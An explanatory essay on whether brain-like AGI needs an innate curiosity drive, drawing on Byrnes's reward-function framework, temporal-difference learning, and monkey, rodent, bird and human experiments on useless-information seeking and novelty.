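# Innate curiosity drives in brain-like AGI: whether designs have them and how they are specified

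## Brain-like AGI, reward functions and innate drives

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence with human-level general ability that learns and makes decisions on principles similar to those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has written about the idea at length, expects such a system to contain an explicit reward function, which is code that scores what happens and so shapes the goals the system learns. Human brains seem to have something comparable, which psychologists call innate drives or primary rewards. For example, people don't have to learn to dislike pain or to enjoy eating when hungry.

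Byrnes thinks curiosity probably belongs on that list, and that a brain-like AGI will need a curiosity drive as well, at least early in its training. A curiosity drive here means an innate drive that rewards novelty, surprise or learning for its own sake. Even without such a drive, any competent planner looks things up when it needs to know them. Distinguishing curiosity from this kind of information-seeking requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with reward.

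### Reward, value and the world model

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which can be a program or an animal, learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. For AlphaZero, a board-game program from the AI company DeepMind, the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the signs were swapped, the same learning algorithm would learn expert strategies for losing instead.

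Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, so the agent also learns a value function, written V(s): an estimate of all the reward still to come from situation s. Most designs shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. In temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train the value function, the agent calculates after every step

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

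where r is the reward it has just received, s the situation it left and s′ the one it reached. The quantity δ is the reward prediction error. It is positive when things went better than the old estimate implied and negative when they went worse, and the agent moves V(s) a small way in its direction. Suppose V(s) is 2, V(s′) is 3, γ is 0.9 and the step earned no reward at all. Then δ is 0 + 2.7 − 2, or +0.7, and the agent comes to rate s more highly. This is how actions that never pay directly, such as opening a manual, become attractive to an agent with no taste for manuals. Some dopamine neurons in the brain respond in a way that closely parallels δ, which is a large part of why neuroscientists took up the framework.

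Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what happens next given the agent's actions. These agents can imagine the result of a plan and use the value function to rate it. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as a not-yet-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The actor proposes actions, the critic is the value function, and "model-based" refers to the world model.

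Reward and value can disagree. In Byrnes's example, the human reward function would assign positive reward to taking an addictive drug, but many people avoid the drug because their value function, trained on everything else they know, assigns negative value to the prospect of addiction. Some also take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids and so in effect edits the reward function to agree with the value function. For curiosity, this means that a person's choices reveal the value function most directly and the reward function only indirectly.

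The world model learns by comparing its predictions with what it then observes, which requires no reward because the observations provide the right answer. Byrnes distinguishes this predictive learning, which changes the model's internal settings, from a *motivation* to predict better, which changes what the agent does. A predictive learner could learn very well from a camera fixed to a wall, without ever choosing where to look. A curiosity drive affects such choices, and therefore which data the world model learns from.

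### Two subsystems in the brain

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), the second post of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs help the animal no more often than chance until it has learned something within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights and an empty flash drive both fit this definition. He puts the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala in this class, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, and calls them the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, works from birth, and sends the Learning Subsystem its rewards.

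In Byrnes's account, the genome specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, and leaves out only the content, so the brain is not a blank slate in the old sense. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no recipe for singing one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, so its song is innate in one sense and learned in another. Curiosity could work the same way, with a hardwired mechanism for judging what counts as new and interests acquired over a lifetime.

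It would be hard for the Steering Subsystem to evaluate thoughts directly, because its own crude senses can detect a looming shape or a face, but it has no access to concepts like debt or popularity. For most drives, Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors, called Thought Assessors, that translate thoughts into the few signals the hardwired circuits can use. Novelty and surprise are harder to hardwire than a looming shape, because what is new to an animal depends on what it has already encountered. The genome can't list this in advance, so the reward circuit needs some signal from the learner itself.

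Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions and the state of the world, and he thinks nearly every reward function in the technical literature is behaviorist. His standard exception is rewards for curiosity and novelty. Engineers call such rewards intrinsic, meaning that the system computes them from the agent's own knowledge or experience, and they call rewards for success at a task extrinsic.

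### Who accepts the picture, and who does not

Adam Marblestone, who once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, is the best-known advocate of the two-subsystem account after Byrnes. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he argues that AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals, which he thinks evolution made numerous and specific. His examples include rewards for play and exploration, which bring no immediate benefit but build skills for later. He writes in the essay that the theory is "far from validated in its details", and he called it "very speculative" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025).

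Some support comes from cell biology. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) draws on recent atlases of every cell type in the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum hold most of the neurons but consist of many copies of a few types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many distinct types in small numbers. This is roughly what we would expect if the first two regions run general learning algorithms and the other two store hundreds of separate innate rules. Chen and Macosko also list curiosity, along with compassion and social bonding, among the innate drives of the steering system. They cite experiments in which stimulating particular cells produces thirst, itch, nausea and a few other states, but they cite nothing for curiosity. They also credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing, so they did not arrive at the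 concept independently.

Jeff Hawkins, the neuroscientist who wrote *A Thousand Brains*, similarly divides the brain into an "old brain" and a "new brain". Byrnes rejects those labels because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both parts. The two also disagree about where motives such as curiosity come from. As Byrnes reads him, Hawkins tends to place a motive like unravelling the secrets of the universe in the cortex, and hunger and sex in the older structures. Byrnes thinks every motive comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. One of his arguments, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), concerns MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game. If its reward were fixed at zero, it would make random moves forever, however good its learning algorithm. A learner with nothing in what Byrnes calls the "reward function slot" has no reason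 to prefer finding things out. The argument shows that curiosity needs a source somewhere in the reward, but not whether that source is a term for curiosity or the ordinary drives for food, safety and company.

Other neuroscientists and psychologists reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. In what he calls a caricature, Byrnes lists among them most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, as well as the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. They think the cortex comes with evolved modules. Another group speaks of "evolutionary pretraining", the view that the cortex resembles a neural network that is already partly trained at birth. Byrnes counts many connectionist modellers, such as Randall O'Reilly, on his side, but says he cannot tell how mainstream his hypothesis is because few people in the field pose the question in his terms.

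The dispute matters here because Byrnes's case for a curiosity drive concerns a cortex that starts from nothing. A newborn cortex that already did useful things would have less need for a reward for exploring. So someone who sides with Pinker can accept that people are innately curious but see little reason why a machine must be.

### Three kinds of ingredient, and a question mark

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem, which supplies the reward function, into three categories. Category A holds whatever a system needs to become generally intelligent. Category B holds everything else in the human Steering Subsystem, including social instincts such as sympathy, guilt and the wish for status, as well as hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders. Category C holds drives that no animal has but programmers could invent, such as a reward for raising a company's bank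 balance or for designing a better solar cell.

Curiosity is the leading example in Category A. The other candidates are a drive to attend to certain things, such as people and language, and a vaguer role in setting up the wiring of the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes marks each of these entries, including curiosity, with a bracketed question mark in his table, and says he doesn't really know what belongs in the category. He observes that curiosity drives seem essential to good performance in machine learning and that humans seem to have one, so he assumes that future AGI will need one too.

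He keeps social instincts out of Category A by pointing to people who are generally intelligent but whose social instincts differ greatly from the norm: high-functioning sociopaths, autistic people, and SM, a patient with no amygdala. If intelligence survives so much variation in a drive, the drive is probably not essential to it. He makes no similar comparison for curiosity, and describes nobody who grew up without that drive, whether or not they became intelligent. His placement of curiosity is therefore much less secure than his placement of sympathy, and the question mark is justified.

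Byrnes's position contains four separate propositions, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next:

- Humans have an innate curiosity drive.
- An AGI that learns from scratch needs one, or it will not become generally intelligent.
- Once the AGI is competent, its developers can probably switch the drive off, because by then it will have learned that seeking information pays.
- Curiosity is not enough on its own, because an agent with nothing else might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people and technology.

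The claim that humans have an innate curiosity drive would be false if all apparent curiosity turned out to be a learned means to food, safety or social status, or a side effect of some other drive. The claim that AGI needs such a drive would be false if someone trained a learner to general competence without a curiosity term in its reward, relying on task rewards, random exploration or well-chosen data. An engineer could test whether the drive can be switched off after training by removing the curiosity term and checking whether the agent still investigates what it should. An agent that had only a curiosity drive and still came to study people and language would refute the claim that curiosity alone does not lead to those subjects.

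If humans lacked an innate curiosity drive, that would be strong evidence against the claim that brain-like AGI needs one, because humans are the one known case of general intelligence produced by a brain. A version of the claim could survive if some other innate drive, such as one towards play or faces, does the same job in humans. Finding that humans do have the drive would be much weaker evidence for the claim, since humans also have traits that general intelligence probably doesn't require, such as fear of spiders. Evolution may have added curiosity because it makes childhood learning faster or safer, and a machine with more data and no predators might manage without it.

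### Drives, goals and habits

Three different things can make an agent seek information, and in ordinary speech all of them pass for curiosity.

An innate drive is a term in the reward function that is present before any learning. It need not correspond to any thought, just as a newborn can like the taste of sugar without having a concept of sugar.

An explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, is a thought that combines learned concepts with the value that past rewards have attached to them. Byrnes's example is a Swedish cake, the prinsesstårta. The first bite sets off hardwired taste circuits, the value function updates, and from then on the thought of the cake is attractive enough to support a plan to find a bakery and order one for next week. The genome contains nothing about this cake or bakeries. In the same way, a person can form the goal of learning Portuguese because of a job in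 Lisbon, without any curiosity about the language.

A learned habit of inquiry is the hardest of the three to recognise. A knowledgeable AGI designing a solar cell might have found over many projects that chasing surprises and filling gaps in its knowledge lead to better designs, so its value function now assigns high value to those activities in general. It looks inquisitive from outside, even though its reward function may contain only a single term, for solar cells. The habit began as instrumental information seeking, and Byrnes expects it to take over from the innate drive in a mature system.

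### A three-part test

Three questions distinguish an innate curiosity drive from things that only resemble one. They apply to both brains and programs, whether or not Byrnes put his anatomical boundary in the right place.

1. Is there a reward term computed from the agent's own knowledge or experience, such as what it predicted, what it believed or what it has met before?
2. Is that term there before learning?
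3. Does it still act when the information is useless, that is, when the agent cannot use it to gain more of any other reward in the situation at hand?

A design has an innate curiosity drive if the answer to every question is yes. The question about a reward term rules out the camera on the wall, which has no goals. It also rules out agents that explore by occasionally taking a random action, a common method in reinforcement learning, because nothing in their reward favors new places over old ones. The question about what was there before learning excludes the solar-cell inventor, whose habit was learned. The question about useless information excludes an agent that seeks information in proportion to how much it calculates the information would improve its decisions, because the agent stops seeking information once it can no longer change a decision.

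An observer who infers an innate drive only from an agent's pursuit of useless information can be mistaken. An agent that has learned over a lifetime that information is usually useful may keep seeking it when it isn't, because value functions generalise. This habit should fade with repetition as δ keeps coming out negative, whereas a drive would respond afresh to each new useless item. But in an adult with decades of contrary experience, the fading may take longer than most experiments last.

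These questions are easier to answer for software than for brains. Anyone with the source code can read the reward terms and see whether they were present at the start, and a short trial shows how the software behaves with useless information. In brains, behaviour with useless information is the easiest thing to observe, while a reward term has to be inferred from neurons. It is harder still to establish what precedes learning, because Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old infant has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn from, and learning may well begin in the womb.

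A woman might read the handbook for her driving-theory exam to the end even though it bores her. The next evening, she might stay up until two reading a history of a polar expedition, even though it will be of no use to her.

She seeks a lot of information when she studies the driving handbook, but this is not evidence of a curiosity drive. It is fully explained by her value function, which rates a driving licence highly, and her world model, which connects the licence with the handbook. If the exam were cancelled, she would stop reading. The expedition has no exam behind it, and she continues even though the information earns her nothing she can name. An innate drive would produce this behaviour, so she does seem to seek information even when it has no use to her.

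A reader staying up late with a book is weak evidence of an innate curiosity drive, because the book offers her more than information. Its characters are in danger, which engages her sympathy. It may also give her a story to tell friends, whose approval is a reward. And she has been reading since she was five, and has found it rewarding. Even without these influences, her staying up late would give no evidence about whether her brain computes a reward from what she doesn't yet know, or whether it had that reward before she learned anything. Better evidence would require information designed to be useless, with no characters in it and nobody to tell, and some way to see whether the brain's reward signals still respond to it.

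## Checking the assumption: does the brain reward useless information?

Psychologists have offered animals useless information since 1952, when L. Benjamin Wyckoff discovered that they will work to see a signal of whether food is coming, even if the signal has no effect on the food. In the modern version of his experiment, the non-instrumental choice task, the subject can get news about a reward but can't act on it. A pigeon or a monkey also can't tell anyone what it learned, which removes one of the complications in the example of the woman and her polar expedition.

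### A gamble with the result announced early

Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, describe the usual form of the task. Each trial has the same steps:

1. The subject chooses between two options, for example a green target and an orange one. Both lead to an uncertain outcome, such as a large reward or nothing.
2. A cue appears at once. After the informative option, the cue shows which outcome is on the way. After the other option, it means nothing.
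3. The subject waits, typically for less than 15 seconds.
4. The outcome arrives, and it is the one that would have arrived without the cue.

When both options give the same reward, a subject that cared only about the reward would have no reason to prefer either. To measure how much the subject values the information, experimenters lower the informative option's reward until the subject switches to the other option.

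### Dopamine neurons and the price of early news

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two rhesus macaques this choice. The monkeys chose by looking at one of two coloured targets. A little over two seconds later, they received either about 1 ml of water or 0.04 ml, with equal probability. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

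The news might still have been slightly useful if a monkey that expected a big gulp could ready its mouth to enjoy it more. The experimenters therefore delivered the water straight into the mouth. They also ran a version in which every trial showed an informative cue 1.5 seconds before the water, so the monkey chose only whether to learn the result immediately or a couple of seconds later. Both monkeys still preferred to learn it immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

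Meanwhile, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from 47 midbrain neurons that they identified as dopamine neurons by their firing patterns. As expected, these neurons fired more at a cue for a large drink and less at a cue for a small one. They also fired more at the informative target than at the other one, before the monkeys had any news of the drink's size. For one of the monkeys, both targets led to an average of 0.46 ml of water (half of 0.88 plus half of 0.04), so a reward prediction error δ calculated from water alone would be the same for both. The difference in firing between the targets was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when that animal chose information more often.

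This is good evidence that the brain's reward system assigns value to the informative target, but weaker evidence of a reward term for information. A target can raise δ without being rewarding itself if what usually follows it has value, and what follows this target includes a cue that signals a big drink. The original reward could be the information or some extra pleasure in that cue. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment doesn't determine which. They also analysed only neurons that responded to water, so the figure of 47 doesn't show how common such responses are among dopamine neurons in general.

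In 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin measured how much water monkeys would give up to learn the result of a gamble early. Coloured columns on a screen showed how much water the monkeys could win from each gamble, and with some gambles they saw the result immediately. According to the University of Rochester, where Hayden and Blanchard worked, the monkeys accepted up to 25% less water for an early result, and wanted one more when the stakes were higher. Hayden compares the choice to buying a scratch card rather than a ticket for a draw after the evening news.

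The 2015 experiment also recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating rewards. Neurons there responded to both water and information, but differently. Hemmelder and Blanchard give the example of a neuron that becomes more active for water and less active for information. Hayden concludes that the two values are still separate at this stage and that the brain adds them together somewhere between the orbitofrontal cortex and the dopamine system. Mice also give up water for useless information, and *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023) reports signals of that information's value in the same region. The orbitofrontal cortex belongs to what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem, so both signals could be products of learning rather than two terms of a reward function.

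### People and monkeys on the same task

Most earlier experiments on information seeking used a single species. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (2024), Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues gave closely matched tasks to 565 people and four monkeys. Each offer showed four possible payouts, which people saw as stacks of one-cent coins and monkeys saw as bars representing juice. The color or texture of an offer showed whether choosing it would reveal the payout early.

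People chose the informative offer 69% of the time. On average they gave up 1.00 cent per trial for it, or 17% of the mean expected payout. One monkey, whose desire for information was typical of the group, gave up 16%. The experimenters had told the people that the information could not affect their winnings, and afterwards used a questionnaire to check that they had understood what the colors meant.

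If people pay for information because it reduces uncertainty, they should pay more when there is more uncertainty to reduce. They did, though not by much, paying 1.06 cents when the outcome was uncertain and 0.72 cents when it was already certain. A cue about a certain outcome carries no new information, so roughly two-thirds of what people paid under uncertainty seems to have been for something else. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted an extra visual cue, or confirmation that the money was on its way. The value of information increased with uncertainty to a statistically significant degree in only 12% of people but in all four monkeys, so the monkey evidence is stronger on this point.

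The experiment also tested which kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose one offer pays 0 or 10 cents with equal probability, and another pays 0 cents a quarter of the time, 10 cents a quarter of the time, and 5 cents the other half. The result of the second offer contains more information, 1.5 bits against 1 bit, because it has more possible outcomes. But the first offer has the larger standard deviation, 5 cents against about 3.5. Both species placed more value on learning the result early for offers of the first kind. So the value of the information to them depends on how much reward is at stake, not on the number of bits. This drive is narrower than what people usually mean by curiosity.

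In two of the monkeys, the experimenters recorded from 375 neurons in the lateral habenula, a small, evolutionarily ancient structure that influences dopamine neurons. Its neurons mostly fire when things go worse than predicted. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka had reported in 2011 that some of them fire both when a monkey gets less juice than it predicted and when it gets less information. In the 2024 recordings, about 19% of responses to offers depended on whether the offer was informative. Many of the neurons fired less for offers with a higher total value, counting both juice and information. Weak electrical stimulation of the habenula while the second offer was on the screen made the monkeys less likely to choose that offer. The effect was equivalent to removing 0.164 ml of juice from the offer for one animal and 0.036 ml for the other. The habenula therefore influences choices in which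 information counts, but because the stimulation lowered the value of the whole offer, this result can't show where the value of the information comes from.

*Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) describes a better candidate for a source, a network found in monkeys. It connects the anterior cingulate cortex with parts of the striatum and the pallidum, which sends input to the habenula. When a reward is uncertain, some neurons in this network become steadily more active until the information is due. Strong activity precedes glances towards the informative cue, and monkeys make fewer of these glances when experimenters temporarily shut down the parts of the network below the cortex. The activity is not comparably related to the pursuit of juice. The network therefore seems to be dedicated to information, but it may not be innate, because both cortex and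 striatum learn from scratch in Byrnes's account.

### Which animals pay, and how much

Ajuwon and colleagues list humans, macaques, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings as species with a robust preference for the informative option. Pigeons and starlings prefer it even when it gives one-fifth as much food as the alternative, which would mean, for example, food on 10% of trials instead of 50%. Rats abandon it when choosing it means giving up a very large share of the food. Goldfish learned what the options meant but showed no preference, and nobody has published a test of an invertebrate.

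Pigeons give up several times as much reward as people do for useless information. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but it is implausible that pigeons are several times as curious as people, which suggests that the same behavior has different causes in different species. Birds in these experiments seem to be less sensitive than mammals to lost rewards. Some other process may also influence their choices, and there are several candidates.

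### Good news, savouring and foraging

Daniel Berlyne, a pioneer of curiosity research, proposed in the 1950s that information is rewarding because it reduces uncertainty. Unlike the other explanations, his implies that the brain computes part of its reward from the animal's own beliefs, as a curiosity drive requires.

Wyckoff's own explanation is conditioned reinforcement, in which a cue that regularly precedes food becomes attractive in itself. On this account, the animal chooses the informative option to see the good-news cue. This explanation needs a further assumption. Suppose each option gives food on half of its trials. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the good-news cue acquires a value of 1, the bad-news cue 0 and the meaningless cue 0.5. The informative option's two cues also average 0.5, so the animal should be indifferent.

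The missing assumption is that good news counts for more than bad news. Wyckoff and later some economists proposed a version that squares each cue's value and includes no term for knowledge or uncertainty. The good-news and bad-news cues still average 0.5, but the meaningless cue is worth only 0.25. An animal with this bias would prefer the informative option even if it gave food on only 30% of trials, since 0.30 is more than 0.25.

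A related idea is savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something good, which economists call anticipatory utility. Someone who learns on Monday that they have won a weekend trip gets five days of pleasant anticipation, which they would miss if they found out on Saturday morning. Bad news may bring dread, but early information is worth having if the savouring outweighs it. *The value of what's to come*, a brain-imaging study in people, found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex during the wait tracked the predicted pleasure of anticipation, separately from the ordinary expectation of reward. Midbrain dopamine regions responded when a cue changed how much there was to look forward to.

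If savouring makes information valuable, earlier information should be worth more, because a longer wait leaves more time to savour. Three monkeys in the 2024 experiments did value information more when it came further ahead of the moment they would have learned the result anyway, and a separate group of 210 people also paid to learn results earlier. Berlyne's theory predicts the same thing if uncertainty is unpleasant, because early news ends the unpleasantness sooner, so the results fit both explanations.

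Attitudes to risk are more informative. If an animal overweights good outcomes in general, it should like gambles as well as early news about them. Most of the people in the 2024 study disliked risk and most of the monkeys liked it, but both species valued information more when the outcome was uncertain. Risk-averse and risk-seeking people each showed this pattern. This is evidence against a single bias producing both the liking for gambles and the liking for early news, though a savouring theory could still fit the results if it applied the extra weight only to the pleasure of waiting.

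Behavioral ecologists have a different explanation, based on how information is useful outside the laboratory. For example, a bird might need 1 second to find a prey item and another 10 seconds to try to eat it. With one kind of prey, the bird succeeds only one time in ten, but it can tell immediately whether it will. It can leave when it won't, so an average attempt takes 2 seconds and yields 0.1 meals, or 0.05 meals per second. With a second kind, the bird succeeds half the time but can't tell in advance, so every attempt takes 11 seconds and the yield is about 0.045 meals per second. The informative prey is slightly better, even though the bird succeeds only a fifth as often. In the laboratory, the bird can't leave after bad news and has to wait out the delay, which reduces the yield of the informative option to about 0.009 meals per second.

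These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows a model that Vasconcelos and colleagues developed for starlings, which Ajuwon and colleagues review. In that model, the bird stops attending once it sees the bad-news cue, so the time after the cue doesn't count against the informative option. Its preference comes from a good foraging rule that works badly in an artificial situation. The original model couldn't explain why rats stop choosing the informative option when they would have to give up a lot of food for it, although later work with pigeons has extended the model to cover differences between species. It explains why birds give up so much food better than any of the other explanations do, and if it is right about them, their behavior is no evidence of curiosity.

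### When only bad news is on offer

Experimenters can test whether an animal wants information or good news by removing the good-news cue. The informative option then turns on a light if no food is coming and does nothing if food is coming, so the animal still gets complete information. An animal that wants to reduce its uncertainty should still choose this option, but one that wants to see a good-news cue has no reason to.

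Ajuwon and colleagues report from several older experiments that pigeons generally don't choose the informative option when it signals only bad news. Rats still prefer that option when no salient cue announces food. A defender of conditioned reinforcement could reply that the rats had learned to treat the interval without a cue as good news. That is possible, but it assumes more about associative learning than the original theory did, and pigeons apparently don't learn this association.

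For humans, "bad news is sometimes better than no news", according to the subtitle of a 1997 paper by Lieberman and colleagues that Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka cite. The "sometimes" seems right, because people put off medical screening, and some investors avoid looking at their portfolios when the market is falling. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov also describe brain imaging in which the midbrain responded more strongly to information when the news was likely to be about a gain than when it was likely to be about a loss. A pure reward for reducing uncertainty would not depend on whether the news was about a gain or a loss.

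Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) compared savouring and uncertainty reduction directly, using information about both gains and losses, because nobody had yet tested which theory describes human curiosity better. There may be no single answer. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov point to large differences between people even within one experiment, with some following uncertainty, others expected reward, and others both. They favor a hybrid theory, and the evidence from rats and monkeys also supports one, since it is compatible with both mechanisms operating at once.

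Macaques also look for information about what they would have received if they had chosen differently. This is hard to explain by the appeal of good news, because the monkey will never get that reward and so has no juice to savour in advance. Ajuwon and colleagues consider rhesus macaques the most convincing case of humanlike curiosity in an animal, and say the question is still open for most other species.

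Conditioning is widespread among animals, yet the goldfish were indifferent, so the researchers who tested them suggested that conditioning may not always be enough to produce the preference. They took this as support for the view that species with the preference have evolved specialised mechanisms for reducing uncertainty. The support is weak, because this is a negative result from one species, and a fish that gave equal weight to good and bad news would also be indifferent, as in the unmodified arithmetic above.

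### Curiosity in the brain scanner

Brain imaging studies have also tested curiosity about information other than news about rewards. Typically, people lie in a scanner, read trivia questions, rate how curious they are about each answer and then see it. When they are more curious, there is more activity in the dopamine regions of the midbrain and in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that also responds to food and money, while they wait for the answer. In another experiment, both hunger and curiosity activated the nucleus accumbens when people decided whether to satisfy them. People will also pay for trivia answers, which have little practical use but can have social value.

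Brain imaging can show that curiosity and money activate the same region, but each measurement averages over a very large number of neurons. Unlike the monkey recordings, imaging can't show that the same cells respond to both, and it can't distinguish a reward from the prediction of one.

The evidence is also less clear for material other than trivia questions. Meliss, Tsuchiyagaito and colleagues (2024), in *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli*, showed 50 people 36 silent videos of magic tricks in a scanner and asked how curious each trick made them. Half could also earn money by correctly estimating how many other people would work out the solution. A week later, a surprise test showed that both curiosity and the offer of money had improved memory for the tricks. Neither had a detectable effect in the usual reward network,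 but both were associated with activity in cortical areas that deal with uncertainty and attention. The reward regions and the hippocampus appeared only in the analysis of how curiosity affected memory.

Meliss and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated too much on reward networks. They may be right, but their experiment also found no effect of money in the reward network, even though money is rewarding. Their method looked for activity that rises and falls in the same way in different people watching the same video, and it may be poor at detecting reward, so the null result for curiosity should count for little. Still, one might have expected the experiment to support the assumption by finding a shared reward signal for curiosity and money with more lifelike material, and it did not.

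Ziv, Ellwood-Lowe and colleagues published the first imaging study of momentary curiosity in young children, *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children*, in January 2026. They showed five- to eight-year-olds pictures of 27 unfamiliar animals in groups of three, and asked which ones they were most excited to learn about. In the scanner, the children then heard a 12-second story about each animal. They remembered more about the animals that had made them curious. In the 51 children with usable scans, those animals also produced more activity in the thalamus, the putamen (another part of the striatum) and two areas of cortex. The nucleus accumbens, which the researchers had chosen in advance to test for motivation, showed no effect.

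The missing effect doesn't much weaken the assumption, because the scans covered only the period when children received the information. In adults, at least one well-known trivia experiment found the dopamine response while participants waited for the answer, not when it came. The positive results are hard to interpret as evidence of an innate drive. The experimenters had told the children they would be asked about the animals later, so the information had some use, and even the youngest children had been learning for more than five years.

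### How much of this is inborn?

Every subject in these experiments had to learn what the cues meant, so the preference for a green target or a striped bar is learned. Any innate part would be whatever makes the information rewarding once the animal knows where to get it.

The strongest argument for an innate ingredient is that the preference persists. A learned habit of seeking information should fade if the information never brings extra reward. But in the 2024 experiments on timing, one monkey provided 87,491 trials of data and another 40,434, and both still valued early news. This rules out the simplest learned explanation fairly convincingly, at least for those monkeys. It doesn't rule out conditioned reinforcement, because the good-news cue is still paired with juice on every rewarded trial, so its appeal should not fade. Even if the preference is innate, it could be a bias towards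 good news rather than a curiosity drive.

People and monkeys value information in a similar way, and even the most primitive living vertebrates have a habenula. Both facts fit an inherited reward for information. But the similarity between people and monkeys is weaker evidence for one than it looks, because two species with the same inherited learning algorithm and similar experience could also learn the same values.

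Evolution might plausibly have built such a reward because it helps animals learn. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that animals learn much faster if cues let them predict rewards in advance, so an animal in a place without such cues would lose most of the benefit of its learning system. In standard models of dopamine, learning depends on advance information, but the information has no value of its own, and in one popular version the learner even avoids it. A built-in reward for information would fix this. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov add that an animal can seldom calculate what a piece of information will be worth, and suggest that the brain adjusts its estimate towards the value that similar information has usually had in nature. That usual value could be inherited or averaged over the animal's lifetime. Only an inherited value would pass the part of the three-part test about what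 was there before learning.

Deciding between them would require studies of development, and Ajuwon and colleagues write that almost nothing is known about how the preference for the informative option develops. They propose testing cuttlefish, which live for only about two years, to see whether younger animals want information more than older ones. In human infants, one recent study recorded brain waves from 16-month-olds and linked stronger responses when they expected informative events to better learning about causes. Sixteen months is late for a test of innateness, though young for this kind of research, and the recordings couldn't show which deeper brain regions were involved.

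On this evidence, macaques very probably have a reward for early news that they didn't simply learn from its usefulness, and humans probably have one too. It is less clear whether the reward comes from reduced uncertainty or from an inflated response to good news, and it may well come from both. But nearly all the single-neuron recordings concern news about the animal's own food and drink. A brain could have this reward and still have no interest in an unfamiliar object unrelated to food or drink. Evidence for that broader curiosity has to come from experiments on novelty.

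## Checking the assumption: novelty seeking and where it sits in the brain

Around 1950 the American psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys mechanical puzzles and no reward for solving them. The monkeys solved them anyway, and kept doing so for many days. They can't have been enjoying the anticipation of food, because none was coming. Ajuwon and colleagues note that some animals take an interest in things that are puzzling but no longer new, so novelty may not explain Harlow's result either.

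Rats have a simpler preference for new places. They explore mazes that contain no food, learn the layout, and spend more time in the parts they don't know. Some leave food to explore a new place. A laboratory rat that has always eaten from the same hopper has had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food, which makes past rewards a less likely explanation.

In 1953 Robert Butler found that monkeys shut in a box would learn which of two coloured panels to push just to see the room outside. This is better evidence of a reward, because the monkeys learned an arbitrary new action to get the view, as they would have for food. But the view may have included people or other monkeys, so the monkeys may have wanted company.

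Berlyne separated perceptual curiosity, which new sights and sounds arouse in any animal, from epistemic curiosity, a desire for knowledge that psychologists have usually attributed only to humans. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven exploration* (2023), find this distinction unclear, since a lasting memory of a new sight is arguably knowledge. They sort experiments by what the animal does. In reactive orienting, the animal turns its eyes, nose or body towards something new, and stops after a few exposures. In an active choice, it has to learn which action leads to something new.

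When looking for an innate drive, it is more useful to distinguish orienting towards something new from learning a new action in order to see it. A fixed rule such as "turn towards whatever is unfamiliar" would produce orienting without any reward, but that rule alone could not explain the learning.

### What babies' looking can show

Babies prefer new things from an early age. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Fantz showed infants pairs of pictures, one of which stayed the same while the other kept changing. From about two months of age, the infants looked less and less at the repeated picture. Later experiments found a preference for new patterns in newborns a few days old.

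A baby that young has had almost no chance to learn that new patterns lead to milk or comfort, so its preference is good evidence that some mechanism favours new things before reward learning could have produced the preference. But that mechanism need not be a reward, because a baby whose response to any picture weakens with repetition will also end up looking at the new one.

How long an infant or animal looks at something is also a poor guide to what it wants. Research often finds that longer looking doesn't carry over into action, according to Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*. They gave Japanese macaques an unrewarded hide-and-seek game on a touchscreen, in which the monkeys pressed one of two buttons to make a puppet appear. The buttons differed in how much the puppet's position varied. The monkeys looked longer when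 the variation was moderate, and they also shifted their presses towards the button that produced it. Newborns can do little except look and suck, so an equivalent test is hard to run on them.

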